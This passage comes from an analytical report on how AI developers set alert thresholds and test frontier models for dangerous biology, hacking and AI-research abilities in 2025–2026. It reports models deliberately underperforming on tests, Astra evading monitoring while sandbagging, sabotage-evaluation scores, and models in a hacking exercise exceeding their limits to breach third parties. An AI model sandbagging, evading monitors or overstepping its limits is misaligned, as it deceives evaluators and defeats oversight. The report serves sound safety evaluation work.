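With scheming, the tests also become less trustworthy as the model advances, because in the later zones it can deliberately do badly on them. A developer would therefore have to act while the model is in the earlier zones, when test results are still informative. But many capable models, including harmless ones, will have those early skills, because a useful assistant has to reason about itself and other people.

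Pistillo and Stix designed the zones mainly to decide who should be told what, and when. They want developers to inform government AI safety institutes as soon as an internal test finds a precursor, and they want the information to be protected more tightly the closer it is to a red line. At the time, developers had often disclosed much later than this. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety report in August, almost three months later. If governments need time to prepare for an ability, such a delay uses up part of the buffer.

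### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose a model passes the alert threshold the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, and the developer then needs time to install safeguards. Its models go on improving throughout. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the buffer has to satisfy

buffer ≥ growth rate × (test interval + time to install safeguards)

Suppose that ability doubles every 4 months, the developer tests every 3 months, and putting safeguards in place takes another 3 months. Ability can then grow for 6 months after passing the alert, which is 6/4 = 1.5 doublings. The developer therefore has to set the alert at 1/2^1.5, or about 35 per cent, of the capability threshold. If the threshold were a hacking task that takes a skilled person 40 hours, the developer would have to act when a model could do one that takes 14 hours.

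The calculation needs a scale on which "35 per cent of the threshold" means something, such as the length of task that a model can complete. This is different from a score of 35 per cent on a test, because a model at the alert level might score zero on a pass-or-fail test of the full 40-hour task.

This buffer is too small for a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a model tests at 34 per cent of the capability threshold in March, just under the alert level, and its successor in June is two doublings better, at 136 per cent. Capability has passed both the alert level and the threshold between two tests, and the developer has no safeguards ready. The developer would need a buffer of 2.75 doublings to cover a jump of that size plus the 3 months of ordinary growth while it installs safeguards.

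| Conditions | Buffer needed, in doublings | Where the alert has to sit |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, tests every 3 months, 3 months to install safeguards | 1.5 | 35% of the threshold |
| The same, but tests every 6 months | 2.25 | 21% |
| The same as the first row, but doubling every 2 months | 3 | 12.5% |
| The same as the first row, but with a jump of two doublings between tests | 2.75 | 15% |
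| The same as the first row, but the developer stops improving its models once the alert goes off | 0.75 | 59% |

With a lower alert of 15 per cent and no jump, the developer would have to begin work on safeguards 11 months before it needed them, and persuade its managers to pay for them when the model had less than a sixth of the dangerous ability. There is also no obvious level at which to stop lowering the alert, since a jump of three doublings would make the 15 per cent alert too late as well.

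Errors in testing also shrink the buffer. If the testers draw out only half of what the model can do, a model that appears to be at 35 per cent is really at 71 per cent. That leaves only half a doubling, or 2 months at the assumed rate, which is less than the time needed to install the safeguards.

The growth rate can also change while the developer relies on it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that AI systems that automate AI research could improve models faster than human testers can follow. If the rate doubled, a buffer that had provided 6 months of warning would provide 3. An ability to speed up AI research therefore shortens the warning a developer can expect for all other dangerous abilities.

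### Progress without more training compute

A developer knows exactly how much training compute it has used, so it could measure the buffer in compute and test again whenever compute had grown by a set factor. This rule could miss dangerous abilities, because Barnett and Thiergart note that they could arise with no increase in compute. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute, while better tools and further training can improve an existing model. For example, the rule would not have triggered a new test when new tooling greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows.

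Some companies instead measure "effective compute", which converts improvements in algorithms into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. This solves part of the problem, but the conversion is an estimate and may differ between abilities. A training method that improves mathematics as much as doubling the compute would could improve hacking far more.

The growth rate in the inequality therefore has to include every source of improvement. A developer also has to keep testing models it has already released, because users continue to build tools for them. If it tests only the newest model, the interval between tests of an older one may be indefinite.

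### How well the tests follow the danger

So far the calculation has assumed that a test will detect a model above the alert level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, consider tests that can miss it. They place all tests on a single scale of danger and give each part of the scale a detection rate, which is high where there are many good tests. The testers' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test detects it. Tests for levels that the model has not reached always find nothing.

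To notice that a model has crossed a threshold, testers need a detection somewhere between the threshold and the model's true level. If the detection rate k is constant over that range, the chance that they miss the crossing is

exp(−k(y − y*))

where y is the model's true level and y* is the threshold. The chance of a miss shrinks as the model becomes more dangerous, because more tests apply to it. Where the rate varies, the exponent is the total of the rates across the range.

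In their illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger reproduce their results:

| Coverage of the tests | Chance of still having missed the crossing at level 10, with the better tests | The same, with the weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good all the way to level 10 | under 0.01% | 8% |
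| Detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| The same fall, with the threshold moved into the poorly tested range | over 80% | over 80% |

When tests are spread evenly across capability levels, the better ones detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 units of further progress and the weaker ones after 1.5. But good tests below the threshold do little to detect the crossing if there are few above it, which is a problem for companies whose models have begun to solve their hardest tasks. Tests beyond the level at which a developer has promised to act are the ones that catch a model that has passed that level undetected, though the developer may think they are unnecessary.

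Weak tests also make models look less dangerous than they are. With a constant rate, the estimate settles about 1/k below the true level, which is half a unit for the better tests and two units for the weaker ones. If one unit were a doubling of ability, the weaker tests would be two doublings behind on average, more than the buffer of 1.5 doublings in the earlier example.

Bova and colleagues use the model to ask how a developer should spend a fixed testing budget. If the developer funds only tests near the level of its current models, its errors build up, because it underestimates those models and uses the estimates to decide which tests the next ones will need. If it funds only tests around a distant threshold, it can't see the trend towards that threshold, and may take the lack of results as good news and cut the budget. They recommend dividing the money between the two kinds of test.

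They also find that a developer that starts late has to build the same tests in less time and knows less about where to aim them. In a simulation of companies under commercial pressure, early spending on tests fell quickly as models became more valuable. The early tests kept the estimates accurate for a while, but the estimates became badly wrong just past the threshold. In such a case, a good record of tracking danger would have misled people when they most relied on it.

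These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates from the tests published by Apollo Research and METR. Real dangers also do not lie on one scale, and different tests may miss them for the same reason. The advice on spending depends less on the exact numbers, because it follows from testers not knowing in advance how dangerous the next model will be.

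### What Google DeepMind wrote

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared address how often the company will test. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to the method described here. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to each of its capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". It also sets alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Testers are supposed to allow for better tools and more computing power at the time of use, so that they test the systems people are likely to build with the model.

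On that definition the buffer has to cover the interval between tests, but not necessarily the time to install safeguards. In the worked example, a buffer for the interval alone would put the alert at 59 per cent of the threshold instead of 35. Google DeepMind does apply some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and when the concern is misuse it can delay a release until the rest are ready. But it says it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches the level, because it can't always foresee what will be appropriate. In those cases it can't know in advance how long the safeguards will take to install.

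The framework's account of testing doesn't specify the size of the buffer or a fixed number of months between tests. It requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions if their abilities have changed enough to undermine the earlier judgement. DeepMind says it may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. This is the right response to faster progress, but the framework doesn't require it.

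DeepMind may also reset an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Some alerts will be false, and a company that could never correct them would soon regret setting a low threshold. However, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company was correcting a false alert or loosening the threshold for its own convenience. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, raise the same difficulty about revisions to the policies themselves. They scored twelve companies' policies, as they then stood, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and they found that phrases such as "may consider" left it unclear what many companies had promised to do.

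The April 2026 version added "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but less severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, and misalignment, and one concerns stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the tracked and the critical levels for weapons. The tracked levels resemble Pistillo and Stix's zones in that they make the company respond earlier. But a tracked level marks a risk in its own right, and DeepMind does not have to show that a model must pass through it to reach a critical level.

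### Anthropic's buffer

Under its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic was to design tests that would trigger while a model was still a factor of six in scaling below the dangerous level. If a developer with this sixfold buffer tested after every fourfold increase, a model could scale by a factor of four past the trigger point before the next test, which would leave a factor of 1.5 for installing safeguards.

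In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, although researchers were still disputing this smoothness. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

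The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results on the same tests. It also lengthened the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, though a fourfold increase in effective compute would still trigger one sooner. The six-month limit was meant to account for improvements accumulated after training, so Anthropic did recognise that a model can become more capable without more training compute.

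By the inequality, a longer interval between tests requires a larger buffer, but Anthropic lengthened the interval when it stopped specifying the buffer. It did so because its teams had found that testing every three months left them too little time to test well, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. A rushed test that misses half of an ability underestimates it by a full doubling. If the ability doubles every 4 months, 3 extra months between tests allow only three quarters of a doubling in additional growth. The change was therefore worth making if the extra time allowed the tests to detect the missing half.

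In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to use a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Distance from the thresholds is the right thing to assess, but the policy gives outsiders no way to check whether it is sufficient. Two companies could look at the same test results and reach different conclusions without either breaking the rule.

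The thresholds then proved hard to locate. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that models had clearly approached some of them, but that it often could not tell whether models had crossed them. In biology, its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

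Slow studies are a problem even when their results are clear, because the time a test takes adds to the interval in the inequality. If ability doubles every 4 months, a nine-month study would describe a model with about a fifth of the newest model's ability. A developer can use quick tests as an alarm and slow ones to check it, but only if it is willing to act on the alarm before the slow results come in. Anthropic says it did this, and installed the relevant safeguards while it was still unsure.

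The July 2026 version contains no numerical buffer. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The public therefore learns about the risk after the company has found it.

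The company also changed what it promises to do after a warning. The 2024 version kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which would have stopped its own models from becoming more capable until the safeguards were ready. Since February 2026 it has committed to delaying only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a model that can automate AI research, though it may still choose to pause in others. It argues that if one careful company stops while the rest continue, the least careful will set the pace. But if a developer may keep improving its models after a warning, its buffer has to cover the time needed to install the safeguards as well as the time between tests.

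## What the tests showed as thresholds were reached, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, AI companies began announcing that their models had reached, or might have reached, thresholds in their own policies, first in biology and then in hacking. These announcements can be compared with the companies' earlier forecasts and with how soon the models went into use.

### Biology

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, covered models that could, among other things, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards. Under the plan, the company would control who could use which features, block dangerous questions and answers in real time, check conversations again afterwards, and quickly fix any newly found way around these defences.

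Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Dataconomy linked the step to the company's concern that more capable models could help people develop weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The 2024 plan had given no date for needing the safeguards, but Anthropic had spent the intervening months preparing, so it could act on an unclear test result without a long delay to the release.

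OpenAI gave a more specific warning on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), where it said it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold for biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach it, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), but the company gave no date. In July, ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, became the first model OpenAI rated High in biology, again as a precaution.

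OpenAI correctly forecast in June what its next models would probably be able to do, but it may have already seen some of the test results. It was running its biology tests during training to get early readings of its models' capabilities. The public got about a month's notice, and OpenAI had already tried early versions of the safeguards on o3.

No single test showed when a model had reached the threshold. By April 2025, o3 had outscored expert virologists on questions about failed experiments, but OpenAI still rated it below High in June. Results for later models were also mixed. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reported that all the models tested beat the median expert on a set of virology questions, but scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs on questions about repairing published laboratory procedures. On a third set, about practical knowledge that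 is rarely written down, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77 per cent, below the experts' consensus score of 80.

Refusals made some results impossible to interpret. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in a set about planning and producing biological threats, so the test did not show what the model knew. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score however little it knows.

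### OpenAI's first High rating for hacking

For cybersecurity, OpenAI defines High as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. The company studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required skill in finding flaws, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill: capture-the-flag exercises, a set of simulated networks, and CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications.

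OpenAI calls the pass marks on these tests "canary thresholds". A model has to reach all of them to count as High, but reaching them does not prove that it is High, so they work like precursor tests.

The score on the capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Much of the improvement came from the new model's ability to keep working on long tasks. OpenAI had trained it to condense its earlier work when it ran out of room for more text and then carry on, and let it do so up to ten times in the tests.

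Irregular tested the same model and saw no such improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of its 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. Irregular concluded that the new model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, but it did not have time to experiment much with the feature for long tasks. The two sets of challenges also differed, so elicitation may not explain the whole disagreement. A developer that relied only on the outside test would have missed the increase.

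OpenAI rated the model below High and forecast that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and faster work on safeguards. On 10 December, OpenAI said it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High, so its preparation no longer depended on a test result. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the warning the same day.

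The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI still placed below High. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026, 79 days after the "near future" forecast, and was the first to reach all three pass marks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the two models compare as follows:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | About the same | About the same |
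| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated networks completed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test of consistency. CVE-Bench has 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so a gain of three percentage points is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The results on the simulated networks are better evidence of progress, but a strict pass mark on CVE-Bench can still make the rating depend on a few attempts.

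OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). Irregular's tests gave more support to the cautious wording. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks but no better at finding flaws or avoiding detection. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

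GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo Research's tests of sabotaging AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. The model also sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would explain this. In 2025, AISI had seen models do this only when told to. A low score from GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore weaker evidence of inability than the same score from an earlier model.

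### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking abilities, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, for use in securing their software. To measure how unusual the model was, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, on which scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

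Anyone extending the line would have expected a model this good in about November 2026. In the earlier worked example of a safety buffer, the developer had six months between the alert and the threshold. A seven-month jump in a single release would have used up the whole buffer.

The jump was clearest in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Evidence about finding flaws was more ambiguous. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so much of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

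Some early comparisons also did not show the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Several tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the April version, and both models scored close to the maximum on many others. Newer tests did show it. On CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing in February, Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of its runs. A developer who had treated that zero as a wide safety margin would have seen another company's model close it within about two months.

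The disagreement over whether anyone could have predicted this is partly the earlier dispute about metrics. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that progress had been mostly continuous, because scores on a hacking test called Cybench had risen from 17 to 100 per cent over eighteen months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Alexander in *Claude Mythos #3*, agrees that people could expect such a model fairly soon but thinks its timing surprised people, probably even Anthropic.

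Anthropic's own index of general ability showed a break too. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that the break reflected Claude models catching up with OpenAI's, which had been ahead on that kind of index. Catching up can't explain Epoch's hacking result, because Epoch's trend includes models from several companies and Mythos Preview was ahead of all of them.

In a passage of the model's safety documentation that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. It interviewed the people involved to check this, but withheld details of the advance because it considered them sensitive. The passage is about the model's general improvement and doesn't show whether Anthropic had trained it specifically on hacking. AISI saw hacking skill as emerging from general AI progress, according to gentic.news.

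The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that targeted training was the main cause of Mythos Preview's improvement at hacking, but stresses that this is speculation without inside information. Hacking suits reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, substantially at programming and less at most other things. Millidge would expect a larger model to improve modestly at everything, so the uneven gains suggest training on particular skills. Millidge also suggests that Anthropic could have turned its safety tests for hacking into training exercises.

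The gap between the early checkpoint and the April version fits Millidge's account, but general training late in development could also have produced it. If Millidge is right, outsiders had little chance of predicting the jump from past scores, and a buffer measured in computing power would have missed it too. Anthropic, however, knew what it was training the model to do and could have expected a large improvement. If the skill came from general progress instead, a developer that avoids training on hacking could still end up with a model that is good at it.

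### AISI's small network

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

Here the graded score showed progress before any model succeeded, as Schaeffer and colleagues had hoped such scores would. A count of finished attacks would have been zero for every model before April 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already completed half the steps. The step count couldn't be used to date the first success, but it was a reason not to assume the zeros would last.

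The network was small and weakly protected, nobody was actively defending it, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the model was still improving when the testers stopped it at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

Mythos Preview also failed Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving industrial control equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. This caution was justified, since a newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Epoch AI was citing the Cooling Tower result by 11 June, so the original finding about Mythos Preview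 held for about two months at most.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from "the past few days".

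OpenAI had rated all its earlier models High or lower. In December 2025 it had warned the public to expect High ratings but had not mentioned Critical. Six months after the first High rating in hacking, it therefore had to respond within days to the Critical threshold, for which its policy requires safeguards during development.

The signal came well before release, but people at OpenAI were already using Astra. The company paused internal work that did not meet its new security requirements, moved tests into isolated environments, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

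Shortly before the Astra results, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and tightened its controls, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). It strengthened them again once it suspected that Astra was Critical, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The changes it had already made after the accident left it with less to do in August.

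On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens, and discovered two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

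Irregular again reached a more reserved conclusion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "hardened" systems but does not specify how hardened they must be, so one tester could count a browser with strong protections as hardened while another did not. A company and a reviewer could then agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

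OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, three weeks after the first warning, and released Astra on 3 September. Installing safeguards took three weeks in this case, compared with the three months used in the earlier buffer calculation. But OpenAI was extending safeguards it had been building since February, and it had slowed some training in the meantime. Although the warning came late in Astra's own development, it was early enough to affect the next training run.

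At release, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group at first and added monitoring for unauthorised actions. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests written to get round its hacking safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break rules overall. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that, when pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. This will make it harder for testers to trust a low score from Astra or a similar model.

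### AISI's hardest network

AISI had meanwhile been building a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that experts reviewed the security of the design and that the builders did not deliberately include a way to break in. The work took five months, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026).

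The cybersecurity test results came out on 1 December 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer".

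A test can give warning of a threshold only if some models partly succeed on it. Measured by completed attacks, Zero Energy went from a 0% success rate with one generation of models to 100% with the next, so it showed the ability only after models had it. AISI would need either a simulation of intermediate difficulty or a score for partial progress to anticipate the next such change. If a new simulation takes five months to build, AISI has to start well before models can complete the current one.

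The models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team opposed them, and a setup error gave them a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. It is still much stronger evidence than the April result, because the target was well protected. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

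GPT-6 Astra had been available for almost three months when AISI published its results. OpenAI had already rated the model Critical, so it had safeguards during that time, but a company that didn't run such tests itself would have learned of the ability only after releasing the model.

### AI research

Thresholds for automating AI research proved harder to assess. One such threshold, Anthropic's AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

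Anthropic had expected this difficulty. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 with its February statement. The report let Anthropic examine some of the danger without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI was more confident that month about GPT-5.3-Codex. It ruled out that the model had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. The model did about as well as its predecessor on a test of making changes to OpenAI's own code, and slightly worse on 20 real problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI's threshold is higher than Anthropic's, which is set at the level of an entry-level researcher, so a model could be clearly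 below OpenAI's threshold and still close to Anthropic's.

The margin shrank quickly after an outside forecast in November 2025. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete tasks of about 2 hours and 42 minutes half the time. Assuming no significant break in the trend, it projected that models were unlikely to reach 20 hours within six months. It also thought that even 20 hours would not be enough to speed up AI research tenfold. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months later. METR estimated 12 hours for that model, but the upper limit of the estimate was 60 hours, so METR could no longer rule out that a model had passed 20.

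Two weeks after its statement on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold. Version 3 of its policy, effective from 24 February, sets the new threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously used this description for AI R&D-5, the next level up. Under the old policy, if a model crossed AI R&D-4, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Version 3 dropped that commitment and recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" for safety at the new, higher level.

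A critic can fairly say that Anthropic moved the threshold just as its models were approaching it. In its defence, the old threshold had become a poor guide to action, and the new policy requires regular risk reports whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The policy also adds a threshold for models that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, which is likely to apply well before a model doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic had argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because that would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive because less depends on the declaration. Williams and Freund came to see the reports as valuable but point out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

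The new threshold may be even harder to test for in advance. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. A company can observe that rate only over months, so without a good stand-in test it would learn that it had crossed the threshold only afterwards. The policy does not yet include such a test. Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would determine whether a threshold had been passed, though it suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

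### What "cannot rule out" means

In biology and hacking, the companies said they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, but did not declare that one had. This may be an early warning. If the pass marks serve as alert thresholds, a developer that acts on them will often do so before the model has the ability. GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest example, because meeting its three pass marks was necessary but not sufficient for the ability, and it failed all of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. In that case, OpenAI's customers faced extra checks somewhat sooner than necessary, which is a minor inconvenience compared with the benefit of having the safeguards in place.

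The same words can also describe a crossing that the developer noticed late. They refer to a model that already exists, so they can't be used to warn that it is about to gain the ability. Astra was confirmed as Critical on 1 September, but it was probably already Critical on 7 August, when OpenAI first raised the possibility, and perhaps for some time before anyone ran the decisive tests. An earlier model may also have crossed the threshold unnoticed, if the testers did not elicit its full abilities.

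Only later evidence about the same model can show whether safeguards came early or late. In biology, the question remains open for Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards because the company's long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. This uncertainty matters little for a decision about release, because the developer should have safeguards ready in either case, but it matters a great deal when a policy requires them during development, as OpenAI's does at its Critical threshold.

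The companies also treated doubt differently from one field to another. In biology and hacking, they acted as if the model had crossed the threshold, which is a form of safety argument. In AI research, where crossing the threshold would have required a full affirmative case, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed but still judged that it had not. The sabotage report covered part of what that case would have included, but an outsider could not tell how much the prospect of having to make the full case had influenced the judgement.

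| Case | What had been forecast | When the signal came | Which moment it came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards planned in October 2024, with no date for needing them | Before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | Public release |
| Biology, OpenAI (High) | In June 2025, that some successors of o3 would reach it | By July 2025 | Public release |
| Hacking, OpenAI (High) | In November 2025, a crossing "in the near future" | By 5 February 2026 | Public release |
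| AI research, Anthropic | Growing difficulty in ruling it out, with no date | No clear signal; judged not crossed in February 2026 | Cannot be determined |
| Hacking, Claude Mythos Preview | The trend pointed to this level about 7 months later | By 7 April 2026 | General release |
| AISI's small network | Average steps completed were rising, with no date for a first success | April 2026 | General release of Mythos Preview |
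| Hacking, OpenAI (Critical) | The public warning of December 2025 covered only High | Early August 2026 | Public release, but not internal use |
| AISI's hardest network | AISI expected it to hold for much longer | Results published on 1 December 2026 | At best, irreversible harm; GPT-6 Astra was already on sale |

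## Behaviours that nobody was testing for

The thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research all concern abilities that companies had named in their policies. Over the same period, researchers and developers came across harmful behaviours that nobody had been testing for. Most were propensities (things a model tended to do), which are harder to look for than abilities.

Testers can check for an ability by giving the model a task that it either completes or doesn't. There is no such task for a harmful propensity, which testers will see only if they create a situation in which the model would choose the harmful act over everything else it could do. If the model behaves well, they have learned something about that situation and perhaps little about others.

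There may also be no trend across models to extrapolate. In 2026 Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that models could solve only by going outside its stated limits, and measured how often they did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. For eight models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5.1, the rates were 21, 27, 22, 39, 82, 12, 31 and 33 per cent, and the fifth could not have been predicted from the first four.

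Pushing a model harder in tests helps less with finding bad behaviour than with finding abilities, because the model may misbehave in ways it never would in ordinary use. Anthropic's exercise used an automated tester that tried to bring out bad behaviour, and the company does not know how often real users create similar conditions.

### Emergent misalignment

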